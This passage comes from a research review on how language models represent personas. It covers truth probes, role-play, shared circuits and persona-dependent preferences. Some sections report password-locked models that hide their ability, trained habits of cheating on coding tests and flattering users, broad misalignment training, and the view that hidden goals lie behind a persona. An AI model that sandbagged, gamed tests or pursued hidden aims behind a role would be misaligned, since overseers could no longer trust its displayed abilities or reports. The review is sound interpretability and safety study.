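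z(s) = (p(s) − average p for false statements) / (average p for true statements − average p for false statements)

A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The "lift" is how far training raises the score of a set of false statements.

The behavioural tests came from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how deeply models believe facts that researchers trained into them. In one test, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply and had the user object that many experts disagree. Another language model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim. In the other test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

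### How far each method went

The personas took hold. With a system prompt, Llama gave its name, birthplace and occupation as the character in 100% of answers, and fine-tuning reached 98%. The biographical examples, which never named the character, reached only 50%. Yet prompting and biographical examples changed the truth representation little. Training had more varied effects on Llama:

| Training | Lift in truth score | False claims defended | Later reasoning consistent with the claim |
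|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen showed the same order on the probe, with lifts of +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

The lifts in the table aren't strictly comparable. The +0.05 is the direct change for falsehoods the persona believed. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe the +0.124 as a gap between those falsehoods and the ones the persona rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, that gap is +0.201 for character training and close to zero for persona fine-tuning. The +0.28 covers only denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, the two kinds of claim that moved most, whereas the 56% covers 13 kinds. It seems safe to conclude that persona fine-tuning changed the truth representation least, but not to say how much more misalignment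 changed it than character training did.

When challenged, the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character but withdrew his claim about the aether, saying he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. His prompt describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so perhaps he backed down because Darwin would have. But the fine-tuned models defended 65% of the statements that were both true and accepted in the persona's era, so modesty can't fully explain the 14% defence rate.

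The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, even plain factual errors whose truth scores had barely changed. A general reluctance to back down must explain some of that 56%, but not all of it, because the misaligned Llama defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

The deeper effect of misalignment wasn't due to more training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's speech, using the same settings and amount of data as for the bad medical advice. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its false claims, while the misaligned model defended 46%. The lift was +0.17 for the Lovelace model and +0.44 for the misaligned model.

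### The persona's own errors fare better

So far the results are close to the prediction for everything short of character training. But the truth probe didn't treat all falsehoods alike once a persona was in place. These are the changes in its raw output at layer 30 of Llama, before any conversion to the scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
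| False, persona would believe it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, persona would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, persona would accept it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple truths from any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

The readings fell for every category, including simple truths. Because a prompt's layout can shift all the readings at once, the researchers rely on differences between categories. With a system prompt, the two kinds of falsehood differ by −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. At layer 56, the difference is +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for fine-tuning, and it is positive for all 15 personas under both methods.

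When the model speaks as Darwin, the probe's score falls less for falsehoods he would believe, such as the existence of the aether, than for ones he would reject, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. If the model represented Darwin's beliefs only under his marker, both scores should fall equally. Some of his outlook therefore seems to affect the representation of truth that was supposed to be independent of him.

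The effect is small on the scale from false to true. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the personas believed scored 0.43 in Llama, only 0.05 higher than before training and well below the 0.86 for truths they accepted. Much of the effect in Llama also doesn't depend on having the right persona. Thirty-two facts from the matching biography produced a difference of +0.88, but facts drawn at random from the other personas' biographies still produced +0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about nobody in particular produced about +0.35. A context full of historical lives may simply make old ideas look more plausible. In Qwen, however, only the matching biography had a positive effect.

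Another result fits the tagging account better. A separate probe was 95% accurate at telling falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). The model therefore has information about which falsehoods people of an era accepted, separate from its information about truth. That information could be tied to the statement rather than the persona, though. The model may associate "The aether transmits light" with the Victorian era whether or not Darwin is in the conversation.

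Prompting, biographical examples and fine-tuning didn't lower the probe's scores for truths the persona would reject significantly more than its scores for other truths. Character training did on Llama, which also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But this drop in scores disappears when they come from the original model's probe instead of one retrained on the character-trained model.

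The choice of probe matters because training can rotate the direction that represents truth. At layer 56, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after the misalignment training and 0.40 after character training. Sturgeon and colleagues take the rotation under misalignment training as a sign that the model's worldview has changed, but by that measure character training changed it more.

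### What does a truth probe detect?

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true. This risk is greatest for the statements that matter most here, such as respectable theories from 1882, because they are more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that truth probes carry over well between most kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but fail on sycophantic lies. These lies resemble lines in a role-play, since the model says both because the situation calls for them.

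The original probe was trained on plain text but used on text laid out as a chat. On the chat text, in Llama, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The results from layer 30, which include the table of raw changes, the comparison of biographies and the +0.124 for character training, therefore deserve less weight.

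The researchers also placed each statement in the user's turn, so Darwin wasn't speaking when the probe took its reading. This is a reasonable way to check whether the general record changes while a persona is present, but it is less informative about how the model represents the persona's own assertions. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's own turn and found no significant change, though the persona still hadn't been arguing for those statements.

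### When the persona has argued the point

Readings taken after a persona has committed itself look quite different. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and read a "factuality" direction at the word "Yes" or "No". For each set of questions they calculated

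margin = sum over questions of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

where φ is the reading along that direction. The margin is positive when the right answers look more factual to the probe.

The researchers' first direction failed when the user declared it "opposite day" and the model began giving opposite answers. The margin turned negative, so the direction may have represented the expected answer rather than the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new direction on data that included opposite-day examples, and it worked under that instruction.

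Even the new direction inverted during role-play. In one scripted conversation, the model's lines describe the spiritual power of chakras and end with it calling itself a god. After Gemma processed this script, wrong answers about chakras got more "factual" readings than right ones. The direction's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%, and the margin on those facts stayed positive. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings on that topic swung back and forth as they took turns.

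Stories had much less effect. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its readings on the topic hardly changed. This suggests a difference between describing a character and speaking as one, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The user's question after the story goes to the Assistant, while the question after the chakra conversation goes to a speaker who has just been making claims about chakras. A closer match would have the user ask what an inhabitant of the Sun believes.

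Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play, since a lasting change of belief wouldn't reverse at the next turn. The swings are still a problem for the tagging account. If the model had one neutral record of truth and kept each speaker's opinions elsewhere, the factuality reading should have stayed the same throughout the argument, but it followed whoever was speaking, at least at the answer. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also followed the current speaker, so models may commonly handle conversation this way.

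The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the aether without any earlier mention of it, while the chakra speaker had been making its case for several turns. The models and probes also differed, and Lampinen and colleagues used only a handful of conversations. They took their readings after the answer, so they couldn't show that the factuality direction had caused it.

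### Facts that stay put while the answers change

A 2024 study by Feng and colleagues suggests how a model could have both a stable record and an unstable reading at the answer. They used propositional probes, tools that read out facts through their binding subspace, to test whether those facts would stay correct when the model's answers didn't.

Researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before passages about two people. On the simplest passages, questioning the model recovered every fact 100% of the time without the instruction and 7% of the time with it. The propositional probes recovered every fact 97% of the time without the instruction and 98% with it. On passages rewritten as short stories, the probes recovered every fact only 55% of the time, but the instruction again made no difference.

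Opposite day had inverted the first factuality direction in Gemma, but here almost the same instruction left the represented facts unchanged. The most likely reason is that propositional probes read the tokens where the passage states its facts, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed the answer. A model could keep a steady record of the facts in the passage tokens and then, at the answer, work out what its current speaker should say. The frame router also makes its selection where the question is asked. This is only a hypothesis, since these studies used different models and none probed both places in the same conversation.

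Training distorted the model's internal representation of the facts more than the instruction did. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, and it then gave no correct answers when questioned. The probes' overlap with the true facts fell from 0.78 to 0.68 (1 is a perfect match), and the share of passages with every fact right fell from 26% to 9%. In a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased. So a stereotype can affect both which gender the model binds to a person and what it says afterwards.

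When a passage had three people, the probes' measure of similarity didn't clearly separate the second from the third. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the overall state in its final token. The facts may remain scattered over the tokens where they came up, rather than being collected in one record that the model keeps up to date.

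### A new role or a new default speaker

A persona's false belief can also come from a statement about that persona. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers gave a model documents saying that "Qwen3", its own default persona, believes something false, such as that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor for a certain enzyme. When the documents were in the context, the model could report that Qwen3 held this belief, but it gave the correct answer when asked about lipoic acid itself. It did so whether the system prompt called it Qwen3 or Claude. This is what one would expect if the model represented the belief as a fact about Qwen3 without changing what it represented as true about lipoic acid, although it also means that the model didn't answer according to Qwen3's supposed belief even when speaking as Qwen3.

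After training on about 20,000 such documents, however, the model acted on the false belief more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when it called it Claude, and most often when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. So a model's weights can link a belief to a named persona, and the name can trigger it. The effect was moderate, varied by fact, and was much weaker for beliefs that could harm the user, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas can form. The model may also have treated the name in the prompt as an instruction to play that character.

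Training can change how a model treats its context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a special tag in the system prompt. They used a method that translates middle-layer activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared often when the tagged fact was false. After the model was trained on documents that each followed their own tagged fact, the words almost disappeared, even for false facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on an unseen fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% as the number of training facts grew to 10,000. Under repeated challenges, the model still abandoned these beliefs more easily than one the researchers had trained in directly.

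The difference between prompting and training doesn't fully explain these results, because fine-tuning on 300 of Darwin's answers hardly moved the truth representation. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning only selects a character the model already contains, while misalignment training changes the model's worldview. The system prompts may be part of the reason. Darwin's prompt was present during both fine-tuning and testing, so the model could keep his errors tied to him. The bad medical advice came with no such character, so the model could tie it only to the default speaker.

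It is unclear whether character training changes the Assistant, the model's default speaker, because the researchers tested the character-trained models with the persona's prompt in place too. They could find out by removing the prompt and asking the Assistant whether the aether exists. If the Assistant defends the aether, the training has spread Darwin's beliefs beyond the Darwin persona.

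## Do all personas use the same circuits for recall, reasoning and planning?

A model playing Charles Darwin might be wrong about the aether and still multiply numbers as well as the Assistant does. The tagging account's last claim is about abilities of this kind, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. One shared process, such as a lookback, finds facts about every character.
2. That process writes the fact into the residual stream at the token where the model needs it, as Prakash and colleagues found with the word "coffee".
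3. The remaining layers read the stream, and their weights are the same whoever is speaking.
4. Every persona therefore has the same abilities available to it.

The first step is unproven for personas a model speaks as, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The same weights would process Darwin's facts even if they reached the stream by another route. The bigger problem is that an ability can be "available" to a model without the model using it for a particular speaker.

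### How a persona could switch a circuit off

The residual stream holds information about the speaker as well as the fact. For example, Danilov and colleagues found Assistant-linked features in late layers. Steele and colleagues could decode whether a colour was believed or real from the same states that held the value slot. A later layer can respond to both kinds of information at once.

Consider a single unit in a feed-forward layer, the kind of layer that processes each token separately. In simplified form, its output is

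max(0, f + p − b)

where f is the signal from the fact, p is the signal from the speaker and b is a threshold. Suppose f is 3 and b is 1. If the Assistant is speaking and p is 0, the output is 2. If the speaker is a confused child and p is −4, the output is 0. The fact and the weights are the same in both cases, but the unit contributes nothing when the child speaks.

Models can learn switches like this. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) notes that Greenblatt and colleagues had already built models that imitate a weaker model and show their real ability only when given a password. A persona could work the same way, but we need evidence on whether ordinary personas do.

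Showing that two personas use "the same circuit" is also difficult. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails to explain the model's behaviour on another version. If a change of wording can have that effect, a difference between Darwin's circuit and the Assistant's might come from how Darwin's prompt is written.

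### An entity-tracking circuit before and after training

The best-known evidence for shared circuits compares models rather than personas. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. The models had to say which object was in one of seven boxes. In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads that were enough for the task. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced each remaining head's output with its average.

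They then kept the same 72 heads in the other models, without adjusting the selection:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, the 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small add-on weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

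Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The heads also kept the same functions. Some identified the position of the right object, others passed that position on, and a final group used it to retrieve the object. Copying the final group's output from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B made Llama-7B as accurate as the arithmetic model.

So training on arithmetic improved a circuit that Llama-7B already had, and also added to it. A new search found about 175 heads in each of the two arithmetic models, including roughly all of the original ones.

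Later work, including the lookback experiments and *Mixing Mechanisms*, has added much of the missing detail. The 2024 result covers one task and a few small models, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It also provides little direct evidence about personas. The circuit was still present in Vicuna, which was trained on chatbot conversations, the kind of training that produces an Assistant, but the test sentences about boxes had no speaker. Nobody tested whether the 72 heads work equally well for different personas, such as a pirate and a librarian.

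Features also carry over from the base model to the chat model. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model also worked on the chat version. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the chat model, and these tended to concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that separate turns. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how much the two models share.

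### Can a model play a weak student?

Models are often bad at playing someone who knows little, which suggests that a persona can't easily switch off abilities it isn't supposed to have. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren on a reading test. The prompt asked for the answer a typical child of 10 or 11 would give and added that the student might make mistakes. The children got 69% of the questions right, while six models playing a child got between 96% and 99%. Within each company's range, the stronger model was less like a child.

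This fits the idea that the reading circuits stay active whatever role the model plays. But the models may also have been unaware of which questions children find hard, or may have treated the right answer as the safest guess about any one child. The scores became much more realistic when Balog and Bakken limited how many statements from the text the model could keep before answering.

Personas can also show too much knowledge in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a written profile listing what it knew and which mistakes it should keep making. In a subtraction lesson, 67% of the departures from the profile involved the pupil knowing too much or being too capable. The researchers chose only transcripts with at least one departure, so this figure doesn't measure how often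 departures occur.

They then replayed moments where a simulated pupil had been too clever for its role. With GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction lessons, the problem recurred in 62% of trials when the model saw only the teacher's question, and in 90% when the system prompt included the earlier conversation. More capable models generally had the problem less often, which seems to contradict the result for Norwegian schoolchildren. The difference may come from the prompts, since a detailed profile gives a strong model rules to follow, while "a typical 10-11 year old" leaves it to guess. In the versions with a conversation, asking GPT-5.5 to reason harder made the problem slightly more frequent.

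Models can also overdo a role. *StudentSim* (2026) describes models prompted to play students, some of which solve problems beyond the student's level while others fail problems the real student would solve. The second kind of error suggests that a persona changes more than the style of the answer.

### What a chess model knows when it plays badly

These tests measure answers, so they can't distinguish a persona that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. Jiao and colleagues distinguished these cases in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human chess players. The model takes a player's rating as part of its input and is trained to reproduce weak players' blunders as well as strong players' good moves. The rating changes the queries in its attention layers, which gives the model a built-in way to switch between skill levels. The researchers selected over a million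 positions in which the model blundered at the lowest rating and chose the best move at higher ones.

Probes for 172 facts about a position, such as whether a piece was under threat, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. So when the model leaves its queen open to capture, it still represents the threat.

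The researchers next tried to recover good moves from the weak player's internal states. The table shows how often the model chose the best move at ratings below 1200:

| Change to the model | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% |
| Amplify features for the relevant fact | 42.7% |
| Retrain the output layer on the strongest player's states only | 80.0% |
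| Retrain the output layer on all players' states | 82.8% |

The fourth row is the best evidence that the retrained output layer uncovered chess knowledge already present in the states, instead of learning it from the right moves used as targets. An output layer trained only on the strongest player's states could find most of the good moves in the weakest player's. Since the original output layer decoded the strong states correctly and the weak ones badly, the low rating seems to disrupt the final choice while leaving most of the necessary information in place.

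This is the clearest case of an ability that is present but unused, though Maia-2 is a small, specialised model, not a chatbot playing a novice. Jiao and colleagues tested for facts about the position on the board, not whether the weak player still looks several moves ahead.

There is a hint of a similar process in a language model. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a model received the same vectors for a chess position with instructions to play at different ratings. When the instructed rating was 2000, its attention concentrated on the squares involved in a checkmate, while at 1100 it spread out over the pieces. This is only one position, and attention patterns alone don't show what caused the move, but the difference is what we would expect if the role affected which information the model looked up.

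### Experts, bad students and introverts

Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't reliably improve its answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, in all four groups of subjects. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, long expert prompts improved answers on information extraction and science but worsened them on coding and humanities. One possible reason is that the prompt puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which makes it worse at recalling facts. In that case, the model would have the same knowledge as an expert that it has as the Assistant, but would use it less well.

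Changing a single word in a persona description has a smaller effect. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain told Llama 3.2 1B that it was a good student, a bad student or one of 14 other kinds, then gave it MMLU questions. Negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by about a quarter of a percentage point compared with positive ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

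To locate the cause, they used activation patching on questions that one persona got right and another got wrong. The largest effects came from feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first feed-forward layer, copying only the state at the persona's word had nearly as large an effect as copying the states at every token. This looks more like one computation with a small adjustment than two separate computations. But the two prompts differed by only one word, so it would be surprising if most of the computation weren't shared.

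Altering the model directly produces larger changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, amplified or suppressed units associated with personality traits, such as extraversion. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten resulting personalities lowered scores on a set of hard reasoning problems and raised scores for following instructions. Low extraversion lowered the reasoning score by 39.5 percentage points.

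High and low levels of every trait, including extraversion, made reasoning worse. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from any particular personality, and it doesn't show that introverts reason with different circuits. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effects on reasoning shrank almost to noise.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) makes the strongest case that personas don't share all their circuits. It reports that different units are active for different personas, and that cutting away parts of a model can isolate a smaller network for each one. Such a network may be enough to produce a persona's manner, but the persona may also use other parts of the full model. Two of these networks could also share most of their reasoning circuits. A better test would remove one persona's network and measure whether another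 persona could still do arithmetic.

### Planning

No published study appears to compare the planning circuits of two personas. Researchers have only recently begun to show that models plan ahead without writing the plan down.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents a word it hasn't reached yet and that representation causes it to produce the word. In one test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on already representing "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise requires activation patching, not just a probe, to confirm that a plan is active.

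*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing personas. It compared the base and instruction-tuned chat versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks. When computing tetrahedral numbers, both versions planned towards the correct next symbol, but the base model also had a competing plan that would have led to a wrong formula. At least in this example, instruction tuning seems to have changed which plan determined the output rather than created the ability to plan.

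These plans are for a word or a line of code. A model would need to choose a goal, hide it and adapt over many steps to sabotage something, and this evidence doesn't show whether a model does that equally well in every role.

### Abilities that come from later training

Post-training could teach a skill to the Assistant alone, though how much it teaches models at all is disputed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They cite another in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities models already have. They expect this to become less true as developers spend more on post-training.

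Even a new skill needn't stay with the persona that learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to pick up one of four habits. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. For each model, the researchers calculated

narrowness = strength of the habit under the training prompt − average strength under other prompts

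The further the model's internal states under the training prompt were from its states under the default prompt, the more the habit tended to stay confined to the training prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those trained under more unusual prompts could stay confined to them.

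Another experiment suggests that the distance is part of the cause. The researchers first trained a "playful" persona to answer as the default would, then taught it to flatter. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. But it also fell to 14.0 when they first trained the playful persona to answer like an amnesiac, so some of the drop came from the extra training.

On this account, what the Assistant learns should usually reach other personas, while what an odd character learns may not reach the Assistant. But these are habits rather than skills, since a model that mentions goblins under one prompt is able to mention them under another. To test whether skills spread the same way, researchers would need to teach a model something it couldn't do before, such as a new cipher, under one persona and test it under the others.

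### Who, if anyone, is behind the persona?

Shared circuits leave open where a model's goals come from. Marks and colleagues call this the question of agency, by which they mean having preferences about the future, working out the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred result. They set out a range of views, which differ in what they imply when a model misbehaves in a role:

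| View | Source of goals | If the model misbehaves in a role |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The persona; the model is a neutral simulator | The goals may disappear with the role, but they direct real abilities until then |
| Router | The persona, plus a simple mechanism that chooses personas | The mechanism may choose that role again whenever it suits what training rewarded |
| Actor | Another persona, which is playing the Assistant | It depends on whether the actor puts its own aims aside |
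| Narrative | The story that the Assistant is in | A helpful character may turn bad without ever having planned to |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, with possibly alien goals | The role is a poor guide to what the model would do without it |

The shoggoth is a tentacled monster from horror fiction, often drawn wearing a friendly mask. In the router view, the goals belong to no character. For example, suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The model might learn to change persona whenever the user seems bored, until it finds one that holds their attention, even if none of those personas wants the user's attention.

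When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. They think this counts against the strongest shoggoth view, because a hidden agent with its own goals would have had no obvious reason to do that, although it would have had no strong reason not to.

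### The coin flip

Another of their tests counts against the idea that the model is only a simulator. The user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The user's message then breaks off just before giving the result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% when heads led to one of the tasks the Assistant most prefers and tails led to one it least prefers. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of preferred and unwanted tasks, swapping which task heads led to. The chat model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

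This is odd because the model was writing the user's words. The Assistant can decline to help with poison, but it can't control how a user's coin lands. The Assistant's preferences still affected the user's text, which is hard to explain if they are only facts stored under the Assistant's marker.

Most of the views are compatible with the result. A shoggoth might have adopted the Assistant's preferences. On the narrative view, the model has learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits now affect everything the model writes. The result rules out only the strictest version of that view, in which the model is still a pure predictor of text after post-training.

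Repeating the test in a conversation where the model has been playing a villain could narrow this down. If the coin began to favour the villain's preferred tasks, the preferences would come from whichever persona was active. If it kept favouring the Assistant's preferred tasks, the preferences would belong either to the Assistant or to something more permanent.

### The same machinery for different goals

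There is some evidence about how preferences change with the persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks as the default Assistant. They trained a probe to predict how much the model favoured each task, then applied it to other personas.

An evil persona's preferences tended slightly toward the opposite of the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with the evil persona's choices. Instead the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but positive. When the model was partway through a harmful answer, the probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones for the Assistant, and higher scores for the evil persona.

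The researchers got a stronger result from steering, in which they added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the other's. Across six personas, reversing the sign moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. A direction learned from the Assistant alone could therefore control what all of them chose. The sharing isn't complete, since each persona's own probe predicted that persona's choices better than other probes did.

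Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stayed the same across personas, as one might expect if a single agent were behind them all, but found no clear sign of any. This is only modest evidence against the shoggoth view, because the probes could detect only preferences that show up when a model chooses between ordinary tasks.

The two personas used the same machinery for opposite goals, which matters for the argument about role-play. Steering along the direction in open-ended conversations made the evil persona more evil, but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. Finding that two personas share a circuit therefore shows that both can use it, but not what either would use it for.

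Philosophers describe this split in different ways. *Fictionalism about Personas* (ICML 2026) distinguishes three positions. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists hold that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists hold that the persona is a fictional character the model produces. The paper defends fictionalism and recommends that interpretability researchers distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that one can recognise again, so a villain who appears for two lines might not count.

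A model playing a fictional saboteur can do real damage if it has access to real files, because the skill at finding a weakness in a program belongs to the model, even if the malice is fictional. Fictionalism therefore doesn't show that misbehaviour in a role is harmless. It better supports a claim about intent, that a villain's threat in a story is weak evidence that the Assistant would carry it out. It can't show that the model lacks the ability to do so. Nor can a weak performance in one role, given how much information the chess model still held when it was playing badly.
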